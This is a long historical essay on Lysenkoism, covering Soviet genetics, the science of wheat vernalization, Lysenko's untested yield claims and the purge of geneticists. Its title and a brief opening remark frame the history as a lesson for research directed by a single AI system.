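# Lysenkoism: Soviet biology under one permitted doctrine, and what it implies for research run through one AI system

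## Heredity, wheat and the organisation of Soviet science in the 1920s

Lysenkoism was a doctrine of heredity and farming, and the political campaign that imposed it on Soviet biology between the 1930s and 1964. Its author, Trofim Lysenko, was an agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family. He denied that genes exist and taught that plants pass on to their offspring the changes they undergo during their lives. Supporters called the doctrine Michurinist biology, after the fruit breeder Ivan Michurin. The Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences (VASKhNIL) met from 31 July to 7 August 1948, in what is now called the August session. Lysenko, the academy's president, condemned genetics there in a speech that Joseph Stalin had reviewed beforehand. The ban that followed lasted until Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, lost power in 1964, according to *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya,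 Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019).

Lysenkoism raises the question of what happens to inquiry when one authority decides what is true. The question would arise again if many copies of a single AI model came to propose, fund and judge most research.

"Deciding what is true" covers several powers that are easily confused. Allocation is deciding which research gets money, posts and equipment. A ministry that pays for ten wheat-breeding stations and no potato stations has allocated, but it may have no opinion about how heredity works. Adjudication is deciding which results and theories count as correct. Stalin adjudicated in October 1947, when he wrote to Lysenko that Michurin's concept was the only scientific one in biology. Suppression is preventing or punishing research that contradicts the approved view, as when a new director dismissed nearly all of the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov's followers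 from the Soviet plant institute after Vavilov's arrest in 1940.

Governments that fund science decide how to divide the money, and most leave researchers to resolve scientific disputes. The Soviet government of the 1920s did roughly the same. It was the main funder of biology and expected results for agriculture, but it let geneticists settle questions of genetics among themselves.

### Two accounts of heredity

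Classical genetics holds that genes carry heredity and that parents pass them on in regular ratios. Genes lie on the chromosomes, thread-like bodies in the cell nucleus. A pea plant has two copies of each gene and puts one, at random, into each pollen grain or egg cell. If a breeder crosses a pure-breeding tall pea with a short one, all the offspring are tall. If the breeder crosses those offspring with one another, about a quarter of the next generation is short, which shows that the gene for shortness passed through the tall plants unchanged.

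Gregor Mendel found these ratios in the 1860s, but biologists took them up only after 1900. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* (Harper, 2017) describes how quickly the theory then spread. William Bateson in England and the physicians around him showed that human hereditary disorders followed the same patterns, and by about 1910 the lead was passing to Thomas Hunt Morgan, who experimented on fruit flies in the United States. Soviet opponents later called the whole theory Mendelism-Morganism. For plant breeders, the theory meant that good soil or careful handling could improve a plant but not the heredity it passed on through its seed. To produce better varieties, they had to find useful genes, combine them by crossing, and select among the offspring for several generations.

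The rival idea, the inheritance of acquired characters, is that organisms pass on to their offspring changes they undergo during life. It is usually linked with the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, though Charles Darwin accepted a version of it. In the 1880s American palaeontologists and zoologists, among them Edward Drinker Cope, Alpheus Hyatt and Alpheus Packard, revived it as neo-Lamarckism. Cope and Hyatt wanted to explain the long trends they saw in the fossil record. *From Environmental Epigenetics to the Inheritance of Acquired Traits* explains that if each generation handed on what it had acquired, evolution would have a direction, which Darwin's theory did not guarantee. The idea also gained support in France, and in Vienna Paul Kammerer argued for it from breeding experiments on amphibians.

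Mendel's followers weakened the case for Darwin's theory for a time, because many early geneticists thought that evolution moved by large jumps, which was hard to reconcile with Darwin's small steps. This left room for older theories. A British volume of 1925, *Evolution in the Light of Modern Knowledge*, had neo-Lamarckian chapters by a leading psychologist, a leading botanist and a leading zoologist. According to *So what do we really mean when we say that systems biology is holistic?*, none of its articles looks Darwinian to a modern reader. *Freudarwin* reports that biologists elsewhere gave up the inheritance of acquired characters only between the wars. A Soviet agronomist who believed in it in 1928 therefore held an opinion that was losing ground but still had professors behind it, though the way that opinion later won was peculiar to the Soviet Union.

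### What cold does to wheat

Farmers sow winter wheat in autumn and spring wheat in spring. Winter wheat comes up, spends the winter as a low tuft of leaves under the snow, and flowers in late spring. Spring wheat ripens the same summer it is sown. A winter variety sown in spring usually keeps producing leaves without flowering, because it needs weeks of cold before it can flower. Botanists call the effect of that cold vernalization. The word also refers to chilling moistened seed so that the plant flowers sooner, a treatment Lysenko named *yarovizatsiya*.

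Winter varieties yield more than spring varieties because they have a long period of leafy growth before they make grain, as Daneels, Martinez-Barrales and colleagues (2025) explain in *Targets and mechanisms of epigenetic regulation in the temperate cereal vernalisation process*. But a hard winter without snow to shelter the plants can kill them. A treatment that let farmers keep winter seed in a shed until April would avoid that risk. However, winter wheat chilled as seed and sown in spring also loses the long season of growth that made it productive, so there was little reason to expect it to keep its whole advantage in yield.

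The treatment was old. Somssich, in *A Short History of Vernalization*, traces it to a Colonel Abbott in the United States, who in 1837–38 soaked winter wheat until it sprouted, left the seedlings in a box in the cold, sowed them in April and May, and got grain. Abbott's contemporaries were already arguing over whether such changes could become hereditary. John Klippart's 1860 book on wheat reported that when winter wheat was sown in spring, a few weak plants ripened; their seed did better the next year, and after several seasons the crop was as productive as spring wheat. Selection is the more likely explanation, although the result looks very much like an acquired habit becoming inherited. Farm seed of the time was rarely uniform, and the few plants that flowered without a winter probably already had the hereditary make-up of spring wheat, so sowing their seed multiplied them. To tell the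 two explanations apart, an experimenter has to start from pure seed and grow untreated plants alongside.

A stranger belief of the same decades was that wheat could turn into chess, a rye-like weed. Benjamin Hodge, a nursery owner in Buffalo, offered 100 dollars to anyone who could prove it, and the New York State Agricultural Society appointed a committee to examine the entries. One claimant produced chess stalks that seemed to grow out of wheat seeds. Examination under a microscope showed that the stalks had grown through or alongside the rotting seeds, and everyone involved, including the claimant, accepted that the experiment proved nothing. This committee also judged a scientific dispute, but its authority was limited to what its members could demonstrate to the other side.

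The first systematic study of cold treatment came from Germany. In 1910 the botanist Gustav Gassner got access to three refrigerators at a seed institute in Hamburg, held at 1–2 °C, 5–6 °C and 12 °C. He varied the crop, the temperature, the length of the cold and the age of the plants. Different crops needed different temperatures, older plants needed colder or longer treatment, and for some crops chilling the moistened seed was enough. Light also mattered. Gassner published the work in 1918, about ten years before Lysenko's first paper on the subject, and it prompted much further research. So neither the effect nor the use of moistened seed was a Soviet discovery. Borinskaya and colleagues add that the earlier researchers had not found that chilling raised yields.

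Molecular biologists have since worked out most of what happens inside the plant, which mainly involves three genes. In autumn, *VRN2* is active and keeps *VRN3* switched off. *VRN3* makes the protein that travels from the leaves to the growing tip and starts flowering. *VRN1*, which promotes flowering, is almost inactive. Prolonged cold switches *VRN1* on, and its product shuts *VRN2* down. The long days of spring can then activate *VRN3*, which increases *VRN1* activity further, and the plant is committed to flowering.

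Cold changes chemical marks on the histones, the proteins around which DNA is wound, without changing the DNA sequence of *VRN1*. Marks that keep the gene open replace marks that keep it closed, and the open state lasts through many cell divisions after the weather warms. According to Daneels and colleagues, it is still unclear exactly which marks preserve this state in cereals.

It is reasonable to ask whether the seed could inherit this state. Mammals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in life, but plants make theirs late, from ordinary shoot tissue that has already been through the winter (Gao, Xu and He, *Seed-based epigenetic resetting through histone modifications*, 2026). In wheat, the open state of *VRN1* does reach the young embryo, but it does not last. In *A molecular mechanism for embryonic resetting of winter memory* (2024), Niu, Gao and colleagues kept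 seedlings of a winter wheat at 4 °C for six weeks and followed the genes into the next generation. *VRN1* was still active in early embryos, then shut down as the embryo developed. *VRN2* stayed silent in the seed until germination, when light quickly reactivated it. With *VRN1* off and *VRN2* active again, the new plant needed a winter of its own.

Spring wheat differs from winter wheat in the DNA itself. Many spring varieties have deletions or mutations in the control regions of *VRN1*, so the gene turns on without cold. *Distinct roles of H3K27me3 and H3K36me3 in vernalization response, maintenance, and resetting* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the embryo silences *VRN1* in both winter and spring wheat, but that only winter wheat regains the closing mark. Chilling winter seed has a similar effect to the mutation, but only for one season, so a farmer would have to repeat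 it every year.

There are exceptions to the rule that plants erase such marks. In *Inheritance of acquired adaptive cold tolerance in rice through DNA methylation*, Song, Tang and colleagues (2025) exposed cold-sensitive rice to cold while it was forming pollen. According to Plantae's summary, *Transgenerational epigenetic cold tolerance in rice*, they kept the heads that set the most seed in each generation. After three rounds the plants tolerated cold, and the tolerance then held for five generations without further treatment. The team traced it to chemical marks on the DNA at one gene, and noted that biologists have rarely seen adaptive changes of this sort. The result does not support the claim that chilling turns winter wheat into spring wheat, because it depended on selecting the best plants in every round and concerns survival in the cold, which is a different trait from the need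 for cold before flowering.

### Who ran Soviet biology

The Communist Party was the only legal party in the Soviet Union. Its Central Committee, and the smaller Politburo within it, set policy, and the people's commissariats (as ministries were then called) carried it out. After the Second World War, biologists sent their complaints about Lysenko to the Central Committee, though neither it nor the Politburo was a scientific body.

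Research was the job of the academies. The Academy of Sciences, an imperial foundation, celebrated its 200th anniversary in 1925. It had 47 full members at the time, ten of them biologists, and half of the members had joined before the 1917 revolution. VASKhNIL, the agricultural academy founded in 1929, had the same structure, with academicians at the top and a large network of institutes and experimental stations beneath them. Its first president was Nikolai Vavilov.

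Vavilov (1887–1943) had studied with Bateson in England before the First World War and was the central figure in Soviet plant science by the mid-1920s. He worked from the plant institute in Leningrad, later known as the All-Union Institute of Plant Industry, or VIR, which had grown out of a Bureau of Applied Botany that the imperial government set up in 1894. The bureau held 301 seed samples in 1901, according to Dzyubenko (2018) in *Vavilov's Collection of Worldwide Crop Genetic Resources in the 21st Century*. Vavilov made collecting the institute's main work. He led more than 100 expeditions across fifty countries between 1915 and 1930, according to *Exploring the nature of science through courage and purpose*. *Management and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources for a Sustainable Agriculture* puts the collection of the 1920s at 50,000 samples.

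Two ideas guided the collecting. The first was that related species vary in parallel, so a breeder who wants a particular trait in wheat should look for it among wheat's relatives and then breed for it. The second was that a crop is most diverse where people first domesticated it, so the expeditions went to those regions. The programme made sense only if classical genetics was broadly right. If breeders could turn any wheat into any other by changing how they treated it, they would not need seed from Ethiopia. A store of 50,000 seed samples is valuable because the useful differences between them are hereditary and a breeder can recombine them.

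The state paid for this on a large scale. Harper writes that Bateson, visiting in 1925, was astonished to find 400 research stations with around 20,000 workers. That year may be too early for the figure, since Somssich credits the 400 stations to Vavilov's time at the head of VASKhNIL, which began in 1929. Either way, few biologists anywhere had comparable resources. Bateson came home convinced that the new rulers were sincere about science, and observed that they regarded it as "the best of all propaganda".

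Genetics was also strong outside the plant institute. Nikolai Kol'tsov, Sergei Chetverikov, Aleksandr Serebrovskii and Yurii Filipchenko led research on subjects from the distribution of genes in different regions to the variation of farm animals. The government encouraged foreign contacts to end the country's isolation after the revolution. Theodosius Dobzhansky and Georgii Karpechenko went to work in the United States and Nikolai Timofeeff-Ressovsky in Germany, while the American geneticists Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller came to work in the Soviet Union. More than 2,000 people attended the first all-Union congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad in January 1929. The country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome, and the main newspapers covered the congress. A year later Vavilov wrote to Dobzhansky that research conditions were constantly improving and that the need for geneticists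 was great.

Central allocation gave Soviet genetics its stations, its seed collection and its students abroad, which counts against the view that government money corrupted the science from the start. It also made the field easy to take over, because much depended on a few posts and the party leadership could choose who held them. Vavilov ran the plant institute, presided over VASKhNIL and headed the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Genetics. Lysenko would later hold two of these three posts.

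### Collectivization and the demand for quick results

The government had backed geneticists because it expected them to help feed the country, and at the end of the 1920s the need became urgent. By Somssich's account, harsh winters with little snow caused severe losses of winter crops between 1925 and 1928. Stalin then set out to industrialize rapidly and to force the peasants into collective farms (kolkhozes), whose grain the state could take. Many of the new farms were badly run. The authorities also removed many of the most productive farmers as class enemies, and local seed varieties disappeared with their farms. Food ran short, and famine followed in 1932–33.

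Better seed could do little about the seizure of grain or the mismanagement of farms, but officials could demand it from scientists without questioning the policy itself. Borinskaya and colleagues describe how the authorities now pressed researchers for work that promised quick results. Breeding is slow because, after making a cross, the breeder must grow and select the offspring over several seasons, test the survivors in different districts, and multiply the seed before any farm can sow it. Soviet geneticists thought they could deliver new varieties in four to five years, whereas chilling moistened seed takes a few weeks.

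## 1928–1935: vernalization becomes policy without controlled trials

Lysenko's work on chilling seed grew out of experiments with peas. In 1925 he finished a correspondence degree at the agricultural institute in Kiev and joined a new experimental station at Ganja, in Azerbaijan. Cotton took all the irrigation water there in summer, so he tried sowing peas, vetch and lentils in autumn and winter, when water was plentiful. The winter of 1925–26 was mild and the peas survived. *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, praised him in an article, and Burda, in *Revelations in Science*, quotes a scholar who thought it greatly exaggerated the results. Zhivotovsky (2014), in *Неизвестный Лысенко* (The Unknown Lysenko), a book defending Lysenko, dates the newspaper's coverage to August 1927 and says he had the attention of the country's leaders from then on.

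The pea variety Victoria does not usually ripen early, but when Lysenko sowed it before winter, it ripened ahead of all the others. He reasoned that Victoria needed more cold than other peas and developed faster once it had had enough. He then sowed cereals on different dates to find out how long a cold spell each variety needed. Nikolai Derevitskii, the head of the station and a prominent specialist in agricultural statistics, encouraged Lysenko to use a method that one of Vavilov's colleagues had designed, according to Borinskaya and colleagues. The work led to a 1928 paper on how temperature affects the phases of development in cereals and cotton. *Pravda* had made Lysenko known before he published it, and *The Soviet Creative Darwinism (1930s–1950s)* lists it as his only long research paper.

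Lysenko's 1928 paper was about when plants flower. Gassner had shown ten years earlier that plants grown from chilled seed flower sooner. Farmers, however, want to know whether chilled seed yields more grain per hectare than ordinary seed, and breeders want to know whether the plant's offspring inherit the change. Lysenko soon answered yes to both questions, though an experiment on flowering dates cannot settle either.

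Vavilov invited Lysenko to speak at a national conference in Leningrad in 1929. Lysenko presented cold treatment there as a way to turn winter wheat permanently into spring wheat, and according to Somssich, the audience took little notice. Nikolai Maksimov, Vavilov's chief expert on plant physiology, already considered Lysenko conceited and unable to take advice from colleagues.

### The family field and the experts' advice

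Lysenko's next demonstration was for the public. He and his father soaked and chilled a large quantity of winter wheat, sowed it in spring on the family's land, and had a ripe crop in summer. Somssich calls this a publicity stunt that Lysenko planned after his disappointment at the conference. In the popular books that Burda read as a child, the idea came from the father, who had kept the grain somewhere cold and damp. Burda wonders whether he was hiding it from the officials who were then confiscating richer peasants' property. People in the countryside saw the spring-sown winter wheat ripen, and local and national newspapers reported it widely.

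The wheat field reproduced Colonel Abbott's result of 1838. To show that the method was worth using, Lysenko would have needed two more strips beside it, one sown with the same wheat the previous autumn and one sown with an ordinary spring variety. Neither Somssich nor Burda mentions either strip. A reporter could see that the wheat was ripe but could not tell whether it was a good crop for that land in that year.

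Aleksandr Shlikhter, the Ukrainian commissar for agriculture, adopted vernalization and promoted it as a miracle technique. His ministry's role was so large that the title of the historian Lukas Joos's chapter, in a volume by Krementsov, deJong-Lambert and colleagues, describes how it "Discovered for Lysenko that He Had Made a Scientific Discovery".

Four leading specialists responded in the national agricultural newspaper on 11 November 1929: the breeders Petr Lisitsyn and Nikolai Tulaikov, the geneticist Andrei Sapegin, and Maksimov. They called vernalization promising, a judgment that Borinskaya and colleagues attribute partly to the demands of the authorities, and advised comprehensive testing before farms adopted it widely. A trial begun in the spring of 1930 would have produced its first harvest within months. Instead, in 1931, the authorities ordered farms to start using the method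 at once.

### From winter wheat to spring wheat

Lysenko had moved in 1929 to the plant-breeding institute in Odessa, where he was given a laboratory. He soon found that farms could not practically chill winter wheat on a large scale, so he turned to spring wheat, arguing that chilled seed would ripen sooner and yield more. Spring wheat was easier to treat, needing one to two weeks at 5–10 °C according to Zhivotovsky, compared with four to seven weeks at lower temperatures for winter wheat.

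But vernalizing spring wheat was also a different proposal from vernalizing winter wheat. Spring wheat doesn't have to survive a winter, so the most a farmer could hope for was a crop that ripened a few days earlier, before a drought or the autumn rains. The British botanist R. O. Whyte, whom Zhivotovsky quotes, thought in 1948 that farmers were unlikely to adopt vernalization generally, except perhaps in parts of countries such as the Soviet Union and India where a few days made a difference. Newspapers had made Lysenko famous for winter wheat, and that fame now helped spread a treatment for spring wheat that had no supporting evidence, not even from a family field.

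The area under vernalized crops grew fast. Vavilov (1935), in *Советское научное растениеводство* (Soviet Scientific Plant Growing), put it at about a million hectares in 1934. Burda gives 2.1 million for 1935, 8.9 million for 1937 and 14 million for 1940, roughly an eighth of the country's 105.4 million cultivated hectares that year. These figures measure how widely farms carried out the order, but a ministry that wanted to report success could easily present them as evidence that the method worked.

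### How Lysenko measured success

Lysenko put the increase in wheat yields at 15%. According to A Medley of Potpourri (2019), a blog with a general history of the affair, he based this figure entirely on questionnaires filled in by farmers and ran no controlled experiments. A blog is weak evidence for a number, but people closer to the events describe the same habits. Aleksandrov (1993), a biologist who lived through the period, recalls in his memoir *Трудные годы советской биологии* (Difficult Years of Soviet Biology) that most of Lysenko's followers knew nothing of strict controls, adequate repetition or statistical reliability. Lysenko enlisted hundreds of collective farms to confirm his discoveries, and told his followers that the main condition for getting the right result was to believe in it. Borinskaya and colleagues add that he rejected statistics altogether, even though he had started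 out under Derevitskii.

A control plot is farmed in the same way as the treated plot, but without the treatment. Wheat trials need one because yield depends heavily on soil, rain, sowing date and the previous crop. A collective farm that chilled all its seed could compare its harvest only with last year's or a neighbour's, and weather or soil could easily account for any difference. A farm that chilled only part of its seed might well have sown the chilled seed on its better land, since the district authorities were watching that field.

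Some farms also had more reason than others to answer the questionnaires, a weakness that even perfect control plots would not have fixed. A chairman whose treated field had done well could send the ministry good news, while one whose field had done badly had to report that an official measure had failed under his management.

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that vernalization has no effect at all. Each farm compares a treated plot with an untreated one, and because no two plots are alike the differences vary from farm to farm. They follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 19%. Half the farms see a gain and half see a loss. If only the farms with a gain send in their forms, the average of what they report is

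σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8 × 19% ≈ 15%,

where σ is the standard deviation. That is the gain Lysenko claimed, from a treatment that does nothing.

Collecting more forms would not correct the error. The average would usually fall within about one percentage point of 15% with 100 replies, and within about a tenth of a point with 10,000, so a larger survey would only make the wrong answer look more precise. The bias remains even if some farms with losses reply. If they reply half as often as farms with gains, the average reported gain is still about 5%. The spread of 19% was chosen to produce the 15% average, and nobody knows how many farms did not reply, so the example cannot show that the true effect was zero, but it does show that Lysenko's survey would have looked the same if the effect had been zero.

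The Soviet Union was well equipped to test vernalization. Vavilov's 1935 article described the state's crop-testing network, run by his own institute, which compared about 2,000 varieties of 100 crops at 192 sites using a single strict procedure. Each site could have divided one lot of seed, chilled half of it, sown the two halves side by side and weighed both harvests. If the differences in yield had the spread assumed above, one season at all 192 sites would have measured the average effect to within about 1.4 percentage points, so a real gain of 15% would have been unmistakable.

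### What Konstantinov found

Petr Konstantinov was a wheat breeder whose durum varieties Vavilov listed among the achievements of Soviet breeding. By 1935 he had analysed a large body of yield data on vernalized crops, and he and his colleagues published their criticism in 1936. According to Burda, a journalist writing long after the events, Konstantinov put the gain at about 4 kg of grain per hectare, while Lysenko had claimed about twenty times as much. Burda does not give the number of trials or their layout, so the exact figure calls for some caution.

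Still, 80 kg per hectare is twenty times 4 kg. Borinskaya and colleagues put ordinary Soviet wheat yields in the late 1940s at 700–800 kg per hectare. At those yields, 4 kg is a gain of about half a percent, and 80 kg is about 11%. Only enormous trials could distinguish a half-percent gain from zero. Somssich reports more generally that no scientific test confirmed the increases Lysenko claimed.

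A gain of 4 kg also has to be weighed against the treatment's drawbacks. Workers had to soak the grain, keep it cool and damp for days, and have it all ready in time for sowing, during the busiest weeks of spring. Handling damaged the sprouting seed, and Burda writes that farms had to sow twice as much to make up for it. Farmers commonly sow more than 100 kg of wheat seed per hectare, so doubling the rate used far more grain than the treatment could add to the harvest. Damp seed was also more likely to carry covered smut, a fungal disease that destroys the grain. Borinskaya and colleagues conclude that by 1935 vernalization had proved unrealistically laborious and sometimes harmful, because it lowered germination.

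Zhivotovsky defends the treatment, arguing that it worked well on small plots with experienced staff and failed on the farms for technical reasons. If the shed was a little too warm or the grain a little too wet, the seed overheated or grew long shoots that snapped in the seed drill. The right temperature and length of treatment differed between varieties, and between districts for the same variety. Working these out locally beforehand would have taken more trained people than the country had.

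Much of this is probably true. But it also supports the four specialists' 1929 request for tests, since a trial in several districts would have exposed these difficulties before a million hectares depended on the treatment. And if collective farms could not carry out the treatment properly, their questionnaires are poor evidence that it raised yields by 15%.

### Why Vavilov supported Lysenko

Vavilov understood comparative trials as well as anyone in the country, and he was one of Lysenko's most valuable supporters. In 1932 he told an international congress of geneticists in the United States that Lysenko's remarkable discovery opened enormous new possibilities for breeders. In the 1935 article he called vernalization one of the greatest recent discoveries in world plant science, and wrote that tests on collective and state farms between 1932 and 1934 had given positive results for yield.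 He added that much remained to be worked out for different plants and varieties, and that how it worked was still very unclear.

His main reason was the seed collection, because many of the plants his expeditions had brought home came from the south and would not ripen in northern Russia. Winter barleys from North Africa, for instance, died in the cold when the institute sowed them at Leningrad in autumn, and never formed ears when it sowed them in spring. After chilling, all the barleys ripened there, including those from Algeria, Tunisia, Morocco and Egypt, and some gave more grain than the best Soviet spring varieties. Algerian winter barleys even ripened beyond the Arctic Circle. Breeders could now grow such plants at home and cross them with local ones.

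Chilling could also solve a problem in crossing plants. A breeder can cross two plants only if they flower at the same time, and distantly related varieties often do not. According to Somssich, Vavilov was first drawn to Lysenko's work because chilling one parent could make it flower at the same time as the other. Breeders still use chilling for this purpose.

These uses were sound, and neither depended on Lysenko's larger claims. A breeder who chills a few hundred seeds to make a cross does not need the treatment to be profitable on a farm, and relies on genes to carry the result into the next generation. But Vavilov's praise for vernalization as a breeding tool also lent his name to a farming campaign. Somssich lists Vavilov's support, along with the fame of the family field, among the reasons Lysenko kept his standing as the failures mounted.

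Vavilov's endorsement of the farm yields is harder to explain, though pressure was part of the reason. After the crop failures and famine of 1932–33, which killed about six million people, the Soviet commissar for agriculture, Iakov Iakovlev, asked him to give Lysenko's work full assistance. Borinskaya and colleagues believe that Vavilov did so in good faith. The 1935 article appeared in an agricultural yearbook and opened with praise for what the party had done for farming, so it was a poor place to question a campaign the government had ordered. Others shared Vavilov's enthusiasm. Aleksandrov recalls that specialists at first took Lysenko for a gifted and energetic man of the people who would do useful work once he had experienced physiologists around him. In 1933 a British agricultural bureau devoted a bulletin to Lysenko's methods, and the English word "vernalization" comes from it.

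### Promises and enemies

The government wanted new varieties as well as new treatments, and Lysenko again gave a shorter estimate than the people who knew most about breeding. Borinskaya and colleagues report that he promised new varieties in two to three years, while geneticists said four to five. Somssich instead writes that the party itself set the term of four to five years in a 1931 decree, that leading scientists protested that even this was unrealistic, and that Lysenko said he could do it in two.

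An official in 1931 could not check either promise. He could only compare them, and two years looked better than five. The geneticists could have matched the offer only by promising something they did not believe they could deliver. Lysenko also responded quickly to whatever the government needed next. A Medley of Potpourri notes that he reacted quickly to each new agricultural disaster, though not with real solutions.

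Lysenko's deadline fell in about 1933 or 1934. He soon announced successes, which Borinskaya and colleagues describe as imaginary, and Somssich writes that by 1935 he had not produced a single new variety. Aleksandrov lists ten of the recipes that Lysenko put forward over his career, including breeding new varieties rapidly by grafting and planting potatoes in summer in the south. Many were old methods that farmers had already tried and given up. The authorities imposed the recipes on huge areas without proper testing or regard for local conditions, and when one failed, another took its place. Testing any one of them would have taken several seasons, and by then the ministry would have moved on to another.

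When a failure was too obvious to ignore, Lysenko blamed enemies. In February 1935, with vernalization in trouble, he told a national congress of collective farmers that there was a class struggle over it. "A class enemy is always an enemy," he said, "whether he is a scientist or not." *Pravda* printed the speech. The idea appealed to Stalin, who was already turning to terror against supposed domestic enemies.

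After that, a poor harvest from chilled seed no longer counted against the method, since it could equally be a sign of sabotage. The speech also made honest reporting more dangerous. A farm chairman with a bad result now had to consider who would be blamed for it, and a scientist who published one, as Konstantinov did the following year, could expect questions about his loyalty.

Lysenko's position only improved. The Ukrainian Academy of Sciences had elected him in 1934, and he had become director of the institute in Odessa. In 1935 VASKhNIL made him a member, and Stalin publicly applauded him, saying "Bravo, comrade Lysenko, bravo".

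## 1935–1941: the dispute over genetics and the arrest of its leaders

By 1935 Stalin had applauded Lysenko, but Lysenko's farming method was failing. That year Lysenko combined his techniques and opinions into a general theory of heredity and presented it as the teaching of Ivan Michurin, who had just died. Michurin's name was useful because he was a railway worker who had spent his money on seeds and gardening books, his nursery had produced more than 130 varieties of fruit, and Lenin had promoted his work. But Michurin bred by crossing distantly related plants, and Borinskaya and colleagues write that his main ideas had nothing in common with Lysenko's.

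Michurin had been somewhat sceptical of Mendel's laws. Vavilov, who had known him since 1920, later explained that this did not hinder his work because fruit growers multiply their trees without seed. A cutting has the same heredity as the tree it came from, so a grower who finds one good apple tree can copy it without knowing what its seeds would produce. Wheat farmers sow seed, so a wheat breeder has to know how the parents' traits will reappear among the offspring.

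### Prezent and Michurinist biology

Lysenko had never joined the party or taken part in debates on Marxist philosophy. His theory owed much to Isai Prezent, a party member since 1921 who taught philosophy of nature and evolution at Leningrad State University. *The Role of Isaak Prezent in the Rise and Fall of Lysenkoism* (Rispoli 2014) says they met in 1929 and worked together from 1934, while *The Soviet Creative Darwinism* dates their first meeting to February 1932. In 1933 Prezent, writing for a government office that assisted scientists, asked specialists whether Lysenko deserved a prize, although neither Lysenko nor any research body had applied for one. Vavilov replied with a warm nomination.

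Prezent had already helped to ruin another field, ecology. In 1930 he attacked it at a congress of zoologists, and the ecologist Vladimir Stanchinskii answered him curtly. In 1933 Prezent and Lysenko went to investigate the nature reserve that Stanchinskii directed, and in 1934 the authorities arrested Stanchinskii.

At first Prezent supported Mendel and Morgan and argued that their work agreed with Marxism. Dialectical materialism, the party's official philosophy, describes nature as a connected whole in constant development, and a capable debater could use it for or against genes. Prezent changed sides after he met Lysenko, and from about 1935 Lysenko's speeches on farming contained Marxist terms. Biologists who disputed Lysenko's results then risked appearing to dispute the philosophy of the state.

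Lysenko taught that heredity is a property of every living particle of an organism and that no special substance carries it. He concluded that a breeder could "train" a plant by changing its food or growing conditions at the right stage of its development, and that its seed would inherit the result. Winter wheat chilled once, for example, would have descendants that needed no cold period. According to Somssich, Lysenko claimed that if someone kept plucking a leaf from a cotton plant, its offspring would eventually be leafless. He also held that grafting, which joins a shoot of one plant to the rooted stem of another, could combine the heredity of both as a cross does.

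These promises required Lysenko to reject genes. If heredity lies in the chromosomes, and chromosomes do not pass from the rooted plant into the grafted shoot, then grafting cannot produce a hybrid. If good soil leaves the genes unchanged, careful farming cannot improve a breed. He accepted both inferences and concluded that the chromosome theory was false.

### The debate of December 1936

VASKhNIL held a special session on the dispute in December 1936. Its official aim, according to the encyclopedia article *Lysenko Case*, was to find a place for genetics within Lysenko's agrobiology, but the session left the two sides further apart. Vavilov twice defended using Mendel's laws in breeding, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller gave the sharpest speech on that side. Lysenko and his followers appealed to dialectical materialism and heckled their opponents.

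Some of the philosophical charges against the geneticists were hard to connect with what they had said. Kol'tsov had proposed in 1927 that a gene is part of a giant molecule, which the cell copies by using the existing molecule as a template. Prezent called his theory of heredity idealist, meaning that it put ideas before matter, even though a molecule is material. This was a serious accusation against a Soviet scientist. Kol'tsov's proposal was close to what biologists later found in DNA.

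Lysenko's side could attack geneticists more effectively over eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children. Kol'tsov and some other early Soviet geneticists had been associated with it. In 1933 Nazi Germany passed a eugenics law, and by the mid-1930s Soviet readers were learning what it meant in practice. Muller, who favoured a voluntary, socialist eugenics, made the association worse. In mid-1936, on the advice of the medical geneticist Solomon Levit, he sent Stalin a long letter and a copy of his book on the subject, *Out of the Night*, as Indiana University Libraries' *Hermann J. Muller* recounts. Stalin had the book translated and was appalled. Harper believes the letter set off the destruction of Soviet genetics. That is a lot to attribute to one letter, since the political attacks had been growing for several years, but the letter probably did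 hasten the end of Soviet human genetics.

Levit directed the Moscow Institute of Medical Genetics, whose staff studied inherited disease in families and common conditions such as diabetes. Soviet researchers were about twenty years ahead of Western ones in methods for making human chromosomes visible. Early in 1937 the authorities closed the institute and imprisoned Levit, and they later shot him. Vavilov had persuaded them to host the international genetics congress in Moscow that year, but they first banned all papers on human genetics from it and then cancelled it.

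Harper judges that the geneticists clearly won the scientific argument at the December 1936 session, and that the session's real effect was to identify the defenders of genetics. These defenders had spoken under their own names a few months before the terror reached the academy's leadership.

### The purge of VASKhNIL

Vavilov was no longer president of the academy by then. Borinskaya and colleagues date his dismissal to 1935, though Somssich places it after the 1936 session. A. I. Muralov succeeded him. In April 1937 Lysenko complained to the academy's governing board that its leaders gave his work poor support and that he had to ask for help. Soon afterwards the authorities shot Muralov and his deputies, A. S. Bondarenko and G. K. Meister. Between 1936 and 1938 they shot 12 of the academy's 52 academicians on false charges.

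In 1938 Lysenko became president of the academy that directed Soviet agricultural research, which gave his side of the dispute control over much of the allocation of posts and money. He could not yet rule on disputes in all of biology, because geneticists still worked in the universities and in the Academy of Sciences, where Vavilov ran the Institute of Genetics.

### Chailakhyan's flowering hormone

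The plant physiologist Mikhail Chailakhyan studied what causes plants to flower, the question that had made Lysenko famous. Chrysanthemums flower sooner when the days are short. Chailakhyan found that exposing only the leaves to short days triggered flowering, though the flowers form at the tip of the stem. He then grafted the stem of a plant that flowers in long days onto the leaves of one that flowers in short days, and the grafted stem flowered in short days. Something had evidently passed from the leaves into the stem, and in 1936 he proposed that it was a hormone, which he named florigen.

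Chailakhyan had shown that the leaves send a signal, which in wheat is the protein made by *VRN3*. No one could have identified that protein with the methods of the 1930s.

When Chailakhyan defended his thesis in 1938, Lysenko was on the committee. Chailakhyan recalled fifty years later that Lysenko flew into a rage and attacked his hormone theory in short, disconnected phrases. Lysenko taught that outside conditions direct a plant's development, and he would not accept a hormone made inside the plant. The objection was weak even by Lysenko's own doctrine, because in Chailakhyan's experiments an outside condition, the length of the day, determined whether the leaves sent the signal. Vavilov suggested that Chailakhyan submit an edited version that might satisfy both sides, but Lysenko refused.

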